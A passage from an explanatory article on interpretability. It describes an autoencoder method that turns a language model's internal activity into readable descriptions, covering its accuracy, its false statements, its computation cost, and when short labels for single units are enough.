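Here h̄ is the average activity, so the score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so several hundred tokens of text still lost 20 to 40 percent of the variance. However, variance is a poor guide to how much of the lost information the model uses.

This training doesn't reward readable text, and in early experiments the two copies sometimes communicated in gibberish. The team avoided this by first training the copies on summaries written by another language model. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

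The method's main advantage is that it can reveal variables nobody thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the question, well before the answer began. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

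The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about details, and that statements that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. Researchers can test a description by editing it. When the model was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the old and new versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme, but the method worked only about half the time.

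A more basic limitation for studying a single unit is that this approach describes all of the residual stream's activity at one token, and nobody can tell which part of that activity led to a given phrase. A description that mentions trust therefore doesn't show that there is a trust unit or even a trust direction. The method also takes a lot of computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description is about 500 tokens long.

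### Why short labels are still useful

A full description of a unit can be harder to test than a single word. If someone says that a unit represents trust, other people can check whether new texts about trust activate it, and whether texts unrelated to trust do too. A description several paragraphs long makes many claims at once, and readers may remember mainly the ones that turn out to be right.

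Coarse labels may also be more accurate than fine ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this for whole patterns of activity, and it is plausible for single units too, since a broader claim is more likely to be true. "Something to do with agreements and reliance" would be true of every text that activates the invented unit, while "trust between people" would be true of 20 texts out of 420. But a broad label predicts less. A reader could not tell from this one that the unit is more than three times as active for trust as for contracts.

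How coarse a label can be depends on its use. "Trust unit" is good enough for someone using the invented unit to raise an alarm when its activity goes above 5, because the alarm is right every time on these 1,000 texts. But anyone who plans to remove the unit to make a model less trusting needs the longer description, because the removal changes the unit's activity on 420 texts, and 400 of them are about contracts and security.
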